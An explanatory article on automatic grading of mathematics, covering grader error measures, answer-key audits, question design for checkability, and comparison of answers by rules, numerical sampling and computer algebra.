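# Reliable automatic grading of mathematics: error rates, checking by code and computer algebra, and hybrid graders

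## What a grader of mathematics does and how its errors are counted

Automatic grading of mathematics uses software to decide whether work by a student or a language model is right, or how many marks it deserves. A grader is the whole procedure that produces the verdict or mark, including the code that extracts the answer from the text and the comparison of that answer with the key. The answer in the key is the reference answer, and the answer being graded is the candidate answer.

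Benchmarks use graders to score language models on fixed sets of problems, and schools and universities use them to mark homework and examinations. Developers also use them to train language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model writes several responses to a problem, a grader checks each one, and the training makes responses like the accepted ones more likely. A grading error during training therefore affects what the model learns as well as its score.

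### Answers, reasoning, proofs and marks

A final answer, such as a number, a formula or a set, is the easiest thing to grade because a program can compare it with an answer key. FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level problems, asks for short numeric or symbolic answers. According to *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), this format makes automatic grading feasible but is quite different from a research proof.

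A right final answer can come from wrong reasoning. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. This example comes from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which collected such cases from a small language model rewarded in training only for final answers, and sorted them into six types. In one type, the model finds x = −5 where the true value is 5, but the question asks only for |x|. The most common type was a missing check, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Larger models also reached right answers through flawed reasoning. On 32 problems where every right answer from the small model had rested on flawed reasoning, so did 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Mang and colleagues chose these problems to provoke the fault, so ordinary tests would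 probably show less of it.

The gap also varies between models. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had human judges read the arguments behind correct final answers to competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar scores on final answers. When the judges also required a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

Whether a lucky answer counts as a grading error depends on what the grader is for, so anyone counting errors has to decide that first. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of grading errors in training, treats this as the designer's choice. A grader that accepts the 1/4 is right if the target is a correct final answer but wrong if the target is valid reasoning.

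In a full proof, the argument itself is the answer, and there may be no key to compare it with. One false intermediate claim can invalidate the whole proof even if every later step follows correctly from the one before, and the error may not be obvious. Human graders therefore trace the implications from hypothesis to conclusion. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how people and models grade university-level proofs, describes human graders as heavily penalising steps that do not follow, unstated constraints and circular arguments.

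Many competitions and examinations also give partial credit. A common scale for proofs runs from 0 to 7, and *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) describes it for a model grader. A 7 is a complete and sound proof. A 5 or 6 has only minor slips that leave the proof valid. A 3 or 4 contains key ideas, but errors or missing steps make the proof invalid overall, and lower marks go to fragments or work of no value. The step from 4 to 5 matters far more than the step from 5 to 6 because it separates invalid proofs from valid ones. A grader may score most proofs within one mark of the correct score and still misjudge whether many of them are valid.

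### The methods

A rule-based checker standardizes two answers and compares them by fixed rules. It may use a computer algebra system, software such as SymPy that manipulates formulas exactly, to test whether two expressions are equal. A grader can also run a program, such as one that evaluates both answers at several numerical points, or one written by the candidate that must pass a set of tests. A model judge is a language model that receives the work, often with the reference answer, and returns a verdict. A formal proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in its own programming language. A person can also read the work, but this is slow and costs money. Hybrid graders use several of these methods in sequence.

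MathArena, a platform that tests language models on mathematics, uses almost the whole range of grading methods. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how it extracts and compares final answers for contests such as AIME, an American school competition, and checks formal proofs with Lean. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, it combined a jury of model judges with human review, and for the 2025 Putnam competition, it sent the models' proofs to the official jury. How hard grading is depends a good deal on what the grader is asked to decide. Another MathArena test gives models false statements to prove. The model judge's task there is easy because it only has to tell whether the response attempts a proof, without checking any mathematics.

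The methods also tend to make different kinds of errors. In the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, answer-matching rules err mostly by rejecting right answers, while model judges tend to err by accepting wrong ones, though there are exceptions in both cases.

### Counting the errors

For a grader that gives only verdicts, every piece of work falls into one of four groups:

| | Work is right | Work is wrong |
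|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | *a* | *b* (false positives) |
| Grader rejects | *c* (false negatives) | *d* |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

- Base rate, the share of the work that is right: $\pi = (a+c)/(a+b+c+d)$
- Recall, the share of right work that the grader accepts: $r = a/(a+c)$
- False-negative rate: $c/(a+c) = 1-r$
- False-positive rate, the share of wrong work that the grader accepts: $f = b/(b+d)$
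- Precision, the share of accepted work that is right: $a/(a+b)$

Papers divide false positives by different totals, and the resulting rates can differ widely, so the denominator is worth checking. Gupta and Joshi divide by all wrong responses, as above. Mang and colleagues divide by the responses with a right final answer, which are the ones an answer checker would accept, so their "false positive rate" corresponds to one minus precision.

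Suppose a test produces 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right, and the grader has 90% recall and accepts 2% of wrong answers. It accepts 540 right answers and 8 wrong ones, 548 in all. The reported score is 54.8% when it should be 60%, and precision is 540/548, or 98.5%. On a much harder test, where only 50 of the 1,000 answers are right, the same grader accepts 45 of the right answers and 19 of the 950 wrong ones.

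| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 1,000 | 600 | 50 |
| Right answers accepted | 540 | 45 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 19 |
| Reported score | 54.8% | 6.4% |
| True score | 60% | 5% |
| Precision | 98.5% | 70.3% |
| Share of all verdicts that are correct | 93.2% | 97.6% |

The grader is the same on both tests, yet nearly a third of the answers it accepts on the hard test are wrong. Its "accuracy" in the usual sense, shown in the last row, still rises from 93.2% on the easy test to 97.6% on the hard one, because most of the hard test consists of wrong answers that are easy to reject. A grader that rejected everything would reach 95% there. An accuracy figure from an easy test therefore cannot be applied to a hard one, or vice versa.

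Two formulas give the general case:

$$\text{reported score} = \pi r + (1-\pi) f, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With these error rates, the reported score equals the true score only when $0.1\pi = 0.02(1-\pi)$, which happens when one answer in six is right. The grader understates the score when a larger share of answers is right and overstates it when the share is smaller.

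Graders' precision is hard to compare when they have graded different models. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models with two model judges of different sizes, and the smaller judge had lower precision. But each judge graded the output of a different trained model, and the paper cautions that some of the difference may come from how often those models were right.

A grader with low precision can still be useful as a filter. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) consider a user who keeps drawing new answers from a model until the grader accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the share of right answers approaches the grader's precision, provided the model has some chance of solving each problem. They define verifier gain as precision minus the model's own accuracy. In the example, the gain is 38.5 points on the easy test and 65.3 on the hard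 one, so filtering with this grader improves accuracy more on the hard test, even though its precision is lower there.

The reported score can also be written as $f + J\pi$, where $J = r - f$ is Youden's index, or one minus the sum of the two error rates. Here $J$ is 0.88. If one model gets 60% right and another 50%, the reported scores are 54.8% and 46.0%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.8 but their order stays the same. This holds only if the grader has the same error rates on both models. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response, such as its format. Suppose another model gets 65% right but often writes decimals where the key has fractions, and the grader's recall on its answers is only 80%. Its reported score is 52.7%, which puts it behind the model that gets 60% right, and grading more answers would not correct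 the order.

### When the grader gives no verdict

A program can also crash, run out of time or fail to read an answer. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, an audit of four rule-based checkers, defines coverage as the share of inputs that receive any verdict at all:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{n_{\text{accepted}} + n_{\text{rejected}}}{n}.$$

Without this figure, a checker that crashed on every input of some kind would appear to have a false-positive rate of zero on those inputs. Recall also depends on how crashes are counted. Suppose that of the 60 right answers the grader failed to accept on the easy test, 40 were crashes and 20 were rejections. Recall is 90% over all right answers, but 540/560, or 96.4%, over those that received a verdict. A better parser would then recover most of the lost answers, and changes to the comparison rules would recover only the other 20. Xin reports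 rates over both denominators.

### Agreement beyond chance

Often nobody knows for certain which work is right, and the grader's verdicts can only be set beside those of a person or another model. Two graders who both accept most work will agree often even if they decide at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each grader accepted answers at random at its own overall rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. On the hard test above, $p_e = 0.05 \times 0.064 + 0.95 \times 0.936 = 0.892$, so 97.6% raw agreement with the truth gives a kappa of 0.78. On the easy test, 93.2% agreement gives a kappa of 0.86.

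Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 general-purpose model judges with human labels and found that raw agreement was higher than kappa for every judge. On one set of paired chatbot responses, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Ties probably account for some of that gap, because the raw figure excludes them; with two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

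Kappa, too, can mislead when one verdict is rare, because $p_e$ is then close to 1 and a few disagreements can push kappa to zero or below. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tested model judges on rule violations by coding agents, reports kappas of −0.01 and −0.02 for two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred, although raw agreement was high. On a very hard test, where right answers are rare, a low kappa may mean little, so it is safer to look at the four counts.

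For marks on a scale, the usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij} E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}.$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of pieces of work that received mark $i$ from the first grader and $j$ from the second, and $N$ is the number of possible marks. *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) defines $E_{ij}$ as the number expected if the two sets of marks were unrelated. It is the first grader's count of mark $i$ multiplied by the second's count of mark $j$, divided by the total number of pieces. On the 0–7 scale, a disagreement between 0 and 7 counts as much as 49 disagreements of one mark.

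A grader can have a high weighted kappa without ever matching the person's mark. Suppose a person gives ten proofs five 0s and five 7s. One automatic grader gives the same marks, except for a 7 on one of the worthless proofs, and its weighted kappa is 0.80. Another gives 1 for every 0 and 6 for every 7, and its weighted kappa is 0.95. The second grader is clearly better for ranking students, but a user who accepted only a full 7 as completely correct would identify none of the five correct proofs with it. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) gives the customary reading, in which values above 0.70 indicate substantial agreement and values above 0.80 strong agreement. The first grader is at the upper threshold and the second is above it, so the thresholds cannot settle which one to use.

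### Agreement and correctness

Any mistakes in the comparison verdicts carry over into all these agreement figures. If a person errs on 5 of 100 proofs, a perfect grader agrees with that person on 95, while a grader that repeats the person's mistakes agrees on all 100. This is a real problem for proofs, since when two expert judges graded the same proof for Dekoninck and colleagues, they disagreed about one time in ten.

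A stronger model is a doubtful substitute for a person in checking a grader, because models share blind spots. Lu and colleagues tested models as both solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems, some of them mathematical. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family of models, but not from other families. If the grader, the stronger model and the model that wrote the work all come from the same family, high agreement may reflect a shared mistake.

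Repeating the measurement does not expose such errors either. Norman and colleagues found two judges that gave almost the same verdicts every time, yet clearly favoured responses based on their position in the pair. Human review afterwards is better, but it is only partly independent of the original marks. In MathArena's grading of the 2026 olympiad, reviewers checked proofs that the model jury had already marked, and the final marks stayed very close to the jury's. The jury may well have been that accurate, or reviewers who began with its marks may have let some errors stand.

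For final answers, Xin avoids the comparison by rewriting a reference answer with a rule that cannot change its meaning, so any rejection is a false negative. When a rewrite does change the meaning, any acceptance is a false positive. The method needs no human labels or second model. But real candidates do not produce these rewrites in equal proportions, so the method can establish that a checker makes a certain error without showing how much that error affects results on a given test.

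## Setting the question and the answer key so that an answer can be checked

A question setter can prevent many grading errors by choosing what kind of answer to ask for. Integers are the simplest to grade because a program can compare them exactly. A closed formula can take many equivalent forms, so the grader needs numerical evaluation or computer algebra to compare it with the key. For a set of solutions, the grader must check that each solution is correct and that none is missing. If a question asks for an object with a stated property, such as a root of an equation, a graph with no triangles or a counterexample to a claim, a program can test for that property without a reference answer.

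FrontierMath uses only answers that a program can compare. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), from Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, the model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, usually an integer or a SymPy object. The prompt names the expected type. The grader runs the function for up to 30 seconds and never has to extract the answer from prose. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which describes writing problems for the benchmark, gives a stricter rule that the answer must be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits. One answer was an integer of about seventy digits. A blind guess has practically no chance of matching a number that long. A computer can compare hundreds of such answers with very little computation, whereas FirstProof, a project in which people check the proofs, works in batches of ten problems.

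This restriction leaves out questions whose answer is a proof or an explanation. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that it also narrows the range of problems and makes scores sensitive to small slips in format or syntax. Their set of 400 olympiad problems, IMO-AnswerBench, uses a model judge, which can recognise "all real numbers except −4" as the same answer as $(-\infty,-4)\cup(-4,\infty)$. But the problems still need short answers, so the geometry ones are mostly about calculating angles and side lengths.

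### Correct but incomplete answers

Dividing both sides of $x^2 = 2x$ by $x$ gives $x = 2$, and substitution confirms this solution, since both sides equal 4. But the division loses the other solution, $x = 0$. If $C$ is the set of solutions the candidate lists and $S$ is the set of all solutions, substitution can establish that $C \subseteq S$, but a question that asks for all solutions requires $C = S$.

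Checking that no solution is missing requires information beyond substitution, such as a complete key, an equation solver or a theorem. For example, a quadratic has at most two roots, so a list of two different values that both pass substitution must be complete.

A setter can also ask for one number calculated from all the solutions, but has to choose one that changes if a solution is missing. The sum of the solutions of $x^2 = 2x$ is 2 whether or not the candidate found 0. The sum of $(x+1)^2$ over the solutions is 10 with both roots but 9 with only $x=2$.

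*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) bases a scale of checking methods on this difference. A method's level depends on where its standard of correctness comes from and what a pass guarantees, not on how often the method errs.

| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own statement | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem | The answer fits those rules |
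| L2 | An independent source, such as a correct key | The proposed answer is correct |
| L3 | A system that can fully decide one property, such as an equation solver | Nothing is missing, for that property |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | Completeness within that domain |
| L5 | A checker for every possible property | Cannot exist |

Substitution is at L2, and comparing the candidate's set with the output of SymPy's equation solver is at L3. The L3 guarantee covers only a class of problems defined in advance, such as real polynomial equations of degree at most four. Testing more points does not raise the level. In one run that checked answers at sampled values, three wrong answers passed, each because the samples did not include the missing value or gap. A second language model's answer is still at L0 because the two models may make the same mistakes.

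Answer keys fit the scale a little awkwardly. The scale puts them at L2, but comparing an answer with a complete key does catch a missing root. In that case, whoever wrote the key has to guarantee that it is complete.

Yin also tested whether a checking system makes a model's own answers more accurate. The model split each of 20 problems into parts, solved the parts, sent them to a SymPy checker and combined the results. It got 16, 15 and 13 problems right in three runs, while the model alone got all 20 right every time. The checker had passed all 42 of its unit tests, but the model sometimes gave it the wrong subproblem, and the final answer did not always reach the checker.

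Yin concludes that the checking did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Yin suggests that checking is valuable for reporting errors, but presents this as a hypothesis because the experiment did not measure how many errors the checker caught or how many false alarms it raised. The score without checking was already perfect, so the test cannot show whether checking would help on harder problems. The practical lesson for graders is that the condition to be checked should come from the question setter, not from the model under test.

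### Testing an object with a program

A counterexample can be very hard to find but quick to check. The Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, states that a polynomial map from $n$-dimensional complex space to itself has a polynomial inverse if the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a non-zero constant. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that on 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions, discovered using the AI model Claude Fable 5. A program can check such a counterexample by confirming that the determinant is a non-zero constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means it has no inverse.

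*About FrontierMath* describes a separate Epoch AI benchmark of unsolved problems with answers of this sort. Each problem has its own checking program, which may only test an integer solution of a polynomial equation or may need specialised mathematical software. Many important questions do not fit this format, and the benchmark leans towards combinatorics and number theory. Often a program can confirm that an object has the required property, but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates, from rough guesses about each problem, that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that the program could accept.

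Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, used checking programs on a much larger scale. They took 6,748 undergraduate theorems and removed one hypothesis at a time, which often makes a theorem false. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a program for each altered statement, and 4,707 statements remained after filtering. The candidate gives a counterexample as a one-line Python expression, and the program tests whether each remaining hypothesis holds and whether the conclusion fails.

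One of the theorems concerns the minimal polynomial of $\sqrt a + \sqrt b$, meaning the polynomial of lowest degree over the base field, with leading coefficient 1, that has this number as a root. If $a$, $b$ and $ab$ are all non-squares, it is

$$x^4 - 2(a+b)x^2 + (a-b)^2.$$

Without the condition on $a$, $a=1$ and $b=2$ give a counterexample over the rational numbers. The other two hypotheses hold because 2 is not the square of a rational number, but $1+\sqrt2$ is a root of $x^2-2x-1$, so the quartic is not its minimal polynomial. A check typically takes 132 milliseconds.

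Because a language model wrote the programs, one of the authors also judged 177 model outputs by hand.

| | Outputs | Author agreed with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the program | 101 | 99 |
| Rejected by the program | 76 | 74 |
| Total | 177 | 173 (97.7%) |

In one of the two wrong acceptances, the conclusion still held, and in the other, the candidate had constructed a field incorrectly. One of the two wrong rejections occurred because the instructions showed `Matrix` but the program required `sympy.Matrix`. In the other, the altered statement was still true, and the model had correctly answered that there was no counterexample.

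Zouak and colleagues attribute none of these errors to a faulty program. This is hard to reconcile with the first case, where the program must have reported that the conclusion failed. The sample is also small, so although only 2 of the 101 acceptances were wrong, the true share could be as high as about 7%. The author also counted several rejections as correct although the mathematics was right and only the Python was wrong, and a teacher would probably call those false negatives.

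### Errors in the answer key

Comparison with a key works only if the key is right, and published keys contain errors. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, has one of the cleaner keys, but *KisMATH* (2025) found 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions in a random sample of 1,000 problems. The search relied on disagreements between the key and OpenAI's o3 model, so it would have missed any wrong answer that o3 shared. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes a similar audit of an Arabic mathematics test. Reviewers examined every item on which at least one of several strong models disagreed with the key, and removed 199 of the 7,017 items, or 2.8%. Nearly half of the removed items had a wrong key, and the rest had a faulty question or faulty answer options.

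Error rates can be higher in training sets. *RREDCoT* (2026) reports a rate of about 15% in a set of 7,000 problems, based on manual inspection. Among problems marked "Hard" that looked easy and had no worked solution, almost all had wrong answers. Developers who pick out hard problems by choosing the ones a model fails may therefore be collecting problems with wrong answer keys.

The hardest benchmarks have the highest error rates. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The version released in June has corrections to 135 problems and omits another 12, together 42% of the original 350. These totals do not separate wrong answers from faulty questions. A seventy-digit answer prevents guessing, but few people can check it, and a single slip in the setter's derivation makes the key wrong.

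In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark covering mathematics and many other subjects. Outside experts judged the question, answer and reference solution separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams repaired another 1,143, and 689 remained uncertain. The repairs covered wording and reference solutions as well as answer keys, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised benchmark. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points.

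Some errors survived this process. *The Missing Primitive* (2026) drew 200 text-only problems from the accepted and repaired groups, and experts excluded 18 as unsuitable. Of the remaining 182, 15 had a wrong official answer, including two whose answer text was corrupted. Correcting the official answers changed the strongest model's result from wrong to right on 11 problems and from right to wrong on none, raising its score by 6 percentage points.

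Wrong answer keys cause a larger share of recorded failures as models improve. Suppose that 3% of the keys in a 1,000-problem test are wrong, regardless of difficulty. A model that correctly solves half the problems has about 15 correct answers marked wrong, out of 515 recorded failures. A model that solves 95% has about 28 marked wrong, out of 78 recorded failures. Wrong keys therefore cause more than a third of the second model's recorded failures, so checking the failures of strong models is a good way to find wrong keys.

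### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Even a perfect key accepts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, such as getting 1/4 by cancelling the 6s in 16/64. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a Microsoft study, found such answers from several open-source models across the problem difficulties and response-generation methods it tested. Drawing many responses from a model did not reduce the problem.

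The study found that pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of $N$ responses has the right final answer, was especially vulnerable because it gives a model $N$ chances to reach that answer through bad reasoning. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem but has a 2% chance of reaching the right answer this way. It gets credit 2% of the time with one response, but $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%, of the time with 100 independent responses. A large $N$ can therefore make a model look much more capable than it is.

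Question design can reduce the number of lucky answers. Luong and colleagues replaced the variable $n$ in one olympiad problem with a specific value to make the answer harder for a model to guess from a pattern. A long or unusual answer is also harder to guess. A question should also ask for the quantity the reasoning is meant to establish, such as $x$ rather than $|x|$ when the sign matters.

None of this catches every flawed argument, so a setter who cares about the reasoning needs people to read some of the solutions. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), for example, mathematics graduate students with competition experience received each solution with the official one and the results of a preliminary check. They sorted the faults into types such as circular reasoning and mishandled inequalities, and different experts reviewed each annotation over three rounds.

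### Checking a key before use

The errors above suggest a series of checks, starting with the cheapest.

1. Grade the last line of the reference solution as if it were a candidate answer. *ASyMOB* (2025) describes a problem in the OlympiadBench set whose solution ends with $y=\frac12\sqrt{x}$ but whose key reads "$\frac12, \sqrt{x}$". The stray comma makes a rule-based checker reject the right answer. Comparing the key with itself would not have revealed this.

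2. Test the instructions by following them literally, including any example of the required format. This would have caught the `Matrix` error.

3. If a program checks the answer, give it known solutions and near misses that each break exactly one condition. Epoch AI tests its programs on variants of the open problems with known solutions, and also reviews the code. Such programs can still fail: according to *FrontierMath Erdős*, maintainers withdrew two problems in July 2026 because the programs were not reliable enough at recognising correct solutions.

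4. Run several strong models, preferably from different developers, and have a person review every question that at least one of them fails. Start with the questions on which the models agree with each other and disagree with the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance that compared 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Of 69 disputed keys, 63 were wrong, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 cases. The models' agreement is strong evidence, but a person still has to decide.

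5. Review a random sample of the questions that every model passed. A wrong key can escape the previous check if the models make the same mistake or have memorised the published answer.

6. After any correction, give the key a new version number and regrade the old responses. Otherwise a model tested on the new key may seem better than one tested on the old key simply because more of its right answers count.

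## Comparing two answers with rules and computer algebra

Even with a sound question and a correct key, a grader has to determine whether the candidate's answer is equivalent to the key. If the key has $\sqrt2/2$ and the candidate writes $1/\sqrt2$, a character-by-character comparison rejects a correct answer. Rule-based checkers therefore run several comparisons, usually starting with the quick, literal ones, and accept the answer as soon as one succeeds.

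Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, describe a typical grading sequence. To compare ways of fine-tuning a language model, they tested the results on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers include fractions, roots, intervals and polynomials. Their grader extracts the final answer, normalises the notation, compares the two answers numerically and, as a last resort, simplifies the difference between them. The table shows each step for a response ending in `\boxed{\frac{1}{\sqrt2}}`, with parsing as a separate step.

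| Step | Candidate answer | Reference answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | `\frac{1}{\sqrt2}` | `\frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}` | Texts differ |
| Normalise | `\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}` | `\frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}` | Texts still differ |
| Parse | $1 \div \sqrt2$ | $\sqrt2 \div 2$ | Two formulas to compare |
| Compare numerically | 0.70710678… | 0.70710678… | Accepted |
| Simplify the difference | $\sqrt2/2$ | $\sqrt2/2$ | Difference is 0 (step not reached here) |

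### Extracting the answer

The model is prompted to put its final answer in `\boxed{}`, and the grader takes the last such box in the response. To find where the box ends, the grader counts braces, adding one at each opening brace and subtracting one at each closing brace until the count returns to zero. Stopping at the first closing brace would extract only `\frac{1` from the example. If there is no box, the grader searches for a phrase such as "the final answer is".

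Dhanakshirur and colleagues do not use the last number in the text as a further fallback, because numbers in the working can match the key by accident. For example, if the key is 3 and a response hits its length limit just after "now consider the case $n=3$", the fallback would accept an answer that the model never gave. They also expected the fallback to favour whichever version of the model wrote shorter solutions, which would systematically bias their comparison. Under their stricter rule, a right answer with neither the box nor the phrase counts as wrong.

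Taking only the last box can miss part of the answer. If a model writes `\boxed{2}` and `\boxed{-2}` for the two solutions of an equation, the grader extracts only −2. The prompt should include an instruction to put all parts of the answer in one box.

### Normalising and parsing

Normalisation tidies the notation without interpreting the formula. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark built from Putnam competition problems, gives typical rules. Its grader rewrites `\frac12` as `\frac{1}{2}` and `\sqrt2` as `\sqrt{2}`, collapses spaces, and removes commas from large numbers and words such as "degrees" and "dollars".

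Such rules can change the meaning of an answer. Deleting commas correctly turns 12,345 into 12345, but a careless rule would also turn the point (1,234) into the number 1234. Dhanakshirur and colleagues normalise both answers under two conventions and accept a match under either. This can catch a correct answer that one convention would distort, but it also raises the chance of accepting a wrong one.

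Parsing then turns the text into a formula that a program can calculate with. This is hard because LaTeX, the usual notation for typesetting mathematics, records how a formula looks but not always what it means. For example, $f(x+1)$ may be a function applied to $x+1$ or the product of $f$ and $x+1$, and $e$ may be a variable or the number 2.718….

Graders differ in how they treat answers that cannot be parsed. *Putnam-AXIOM* counts them as wrong. *ASyMOB*, a benchmark of integrals, limits and other symbolic problems, uses a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to translate them into SymPy code. About 9% of answers needed this step. The model receives only the extracted answer, not the full response, and does not judge whether the answer is correct. It could still repair or introduce a mistake, so a sample of its translations is worth checking by hand.

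A crude check can be enough when the answers are simple. For the school word problems in GSM8K, whose answers are plain numbers, Dhanakshirur and colleagues strip every non-numeric character and compare what remains. That rule would turn the candidate answer in the example above into 12 and the reference answer into 22, so the two would not match.

### Comparing numerically

If both answers are real numbers, the grader computes their values and accepts the candidate answer if the difference is no more than a small tolerance, here $10^{-6}$. The tolerance allows for rounding error, but it also means that the grader accepts some rounded answers. The decimal 0.707107 differs from $\sqrt2/2$ by about $2\times10^{-7}$ and passes, while 0.7071 differs by about $7\times10^{-6}$ and fails. A question that requires an exact answer needs a separate rule against decimals.

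For formulas with variables, the grader can substitute the same random numbers into both answers and compare the results. *ASyMOB* does this five times and requires the two values to agree to within 0.002% each time. A relative tolerance like this can accept a wrong integer if it is large enough. In one problem, the key has $\frac12\sqrt{x}$, while the computer algebra system Mathematica gives $e^{\frac12(\log x-2\log 2)}$. These are equal for every positive $x$; at $x=9$, for example, both equal 1.5.

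For polynomials, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits the chance that a wrong formula will pass. Let $P$ be the candidate polynomial minus the reference polynomial, and let $d$ be its total degree. If the two polynomials differ, $P$ is not the zero polynomial. Choose a value for each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set of numbers $S$. Then

$$\Pr[P(r_1,\ldots,r_n)=0]\le\frac{d}{|S|}.$$

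With one variable, this follows from the fact that a polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ roots.

Suppose the key is $(x+y)^3$ and the candidate writes $x^3+y^3$. The difference is $3xy(x+y)$, which has degree 3. If the grader draws $x$ and $y$ from the integers 0 to 9, the chance of a false match is at most 30% by the lemma. The actual chance is 19%, because the difference is zero for the 19 of the 100 pairs that contain a 0. With five independent draws, the chance that all five give a false match is $0.19^5$, or about 1 in 4,000. If the grader draws from the integers 0 to 999 instead, the bound is 0.3% for one draw and about 2 in 10 trillion for five. Using a larger set of values therefore strengthens the test with little extra computation. Leaving out 0 and 1 also helps, because wrong formulas often agree with right ones at those values.

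The lemma also covers fractions of polynomials, since $a/b=c/d$ exactly when $ad-bc=0$, as long as neither denominator is the zero polynomial. But it assumes exact arithmetic. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, the grader would accept $(x+y)^3+10^{-9}$ at every point.

### Where sampled points mislead

The guarantee does not hold for many other functions. For real $x$, $\sqrt{x^2}$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive or zero and $-x$ when it is negative. The difference $\sqrt{x^2}-x$ is zero on half the number line and nonzero on the other half, which is impossible for a polynomial. A grader that samples only positive numbers will never detect this difference. With five points drawn from an interval centred on zero, the chance of missing it is $1/2^5$, or about 3%. If the question states that $x$ is positive, however, the two answers are equal, so the grader needs the question's assumptions as well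 as the two formulas.

Restricted domains cause a different problem, because many of the sampled points may be useless. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that discover formulas from data, compares two formulas at 1,000 random points, with each variable between −100 and 100. One of the functions it discusses is

$$\log\left(5-\sqrt{x^2+y^2}\right),$$

which is real only inside a circle of radius 5. That circle covers about 0.2% of the square, so only about two of the 1,000 points would be usable.

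*ERBench* has a better method for choosing points when it generates data. It finds one valid point and expands a box around it in small steps in each direction, testing samples from each added strip. If a strip contains invalid points, it tries a smaller step. For this function, this gives a box with $x$ between −4.47 and 4.47 and $y$ between −2.22 and 2.22. A grader could use the same method, though it would still miss any difference outside the box.

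Near a pole, where a function grows without limit, a tiny rounding error can become a large difference in value, and a grader with a fixed tolerance may reject two equal formulas. Something similar happens near points where a formula becomes 0/0. For any $x$ other than 0,

$$\frac{1-\cos x}{x^2}=\frac{2\sin^2(x/2)}{x^2}.$$

Both sides are very close to 0.5 when $x$ is small. But at $x=10^{-8}$, ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds $\cos x$ to exactly 1, so the left side evaluates to 0 and the right side to 0.5. Numerical comparison can therefore reject equal formulas, although *ERBench* treats this as impossible. Using higher precision or avoiding such points would fix this case.

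### Simplifying the difference

If the numerical comparison does not settle the matter, the grader subtracts one formula from the other and asks a computer algebra system to simplify the result. For the example pair, multiplying the top and bottom of the first fraction by $\sqrt2$ gives

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}-\frac{\sqrt2}{2}=\frac{\sqrt2}{2}-\frac{\sqrt2}{2}=0.$$

Two answers to an indefinite integral only have to match up to a constant. For example, $\sin^2x$ and $-\cos^2x$ are both correct integrals of $2\sin x\cos x$, and they differ by 1. *ASyMOB* accepts such a pair if the difference simplifies to a constant or has the same value at all five sampled points.

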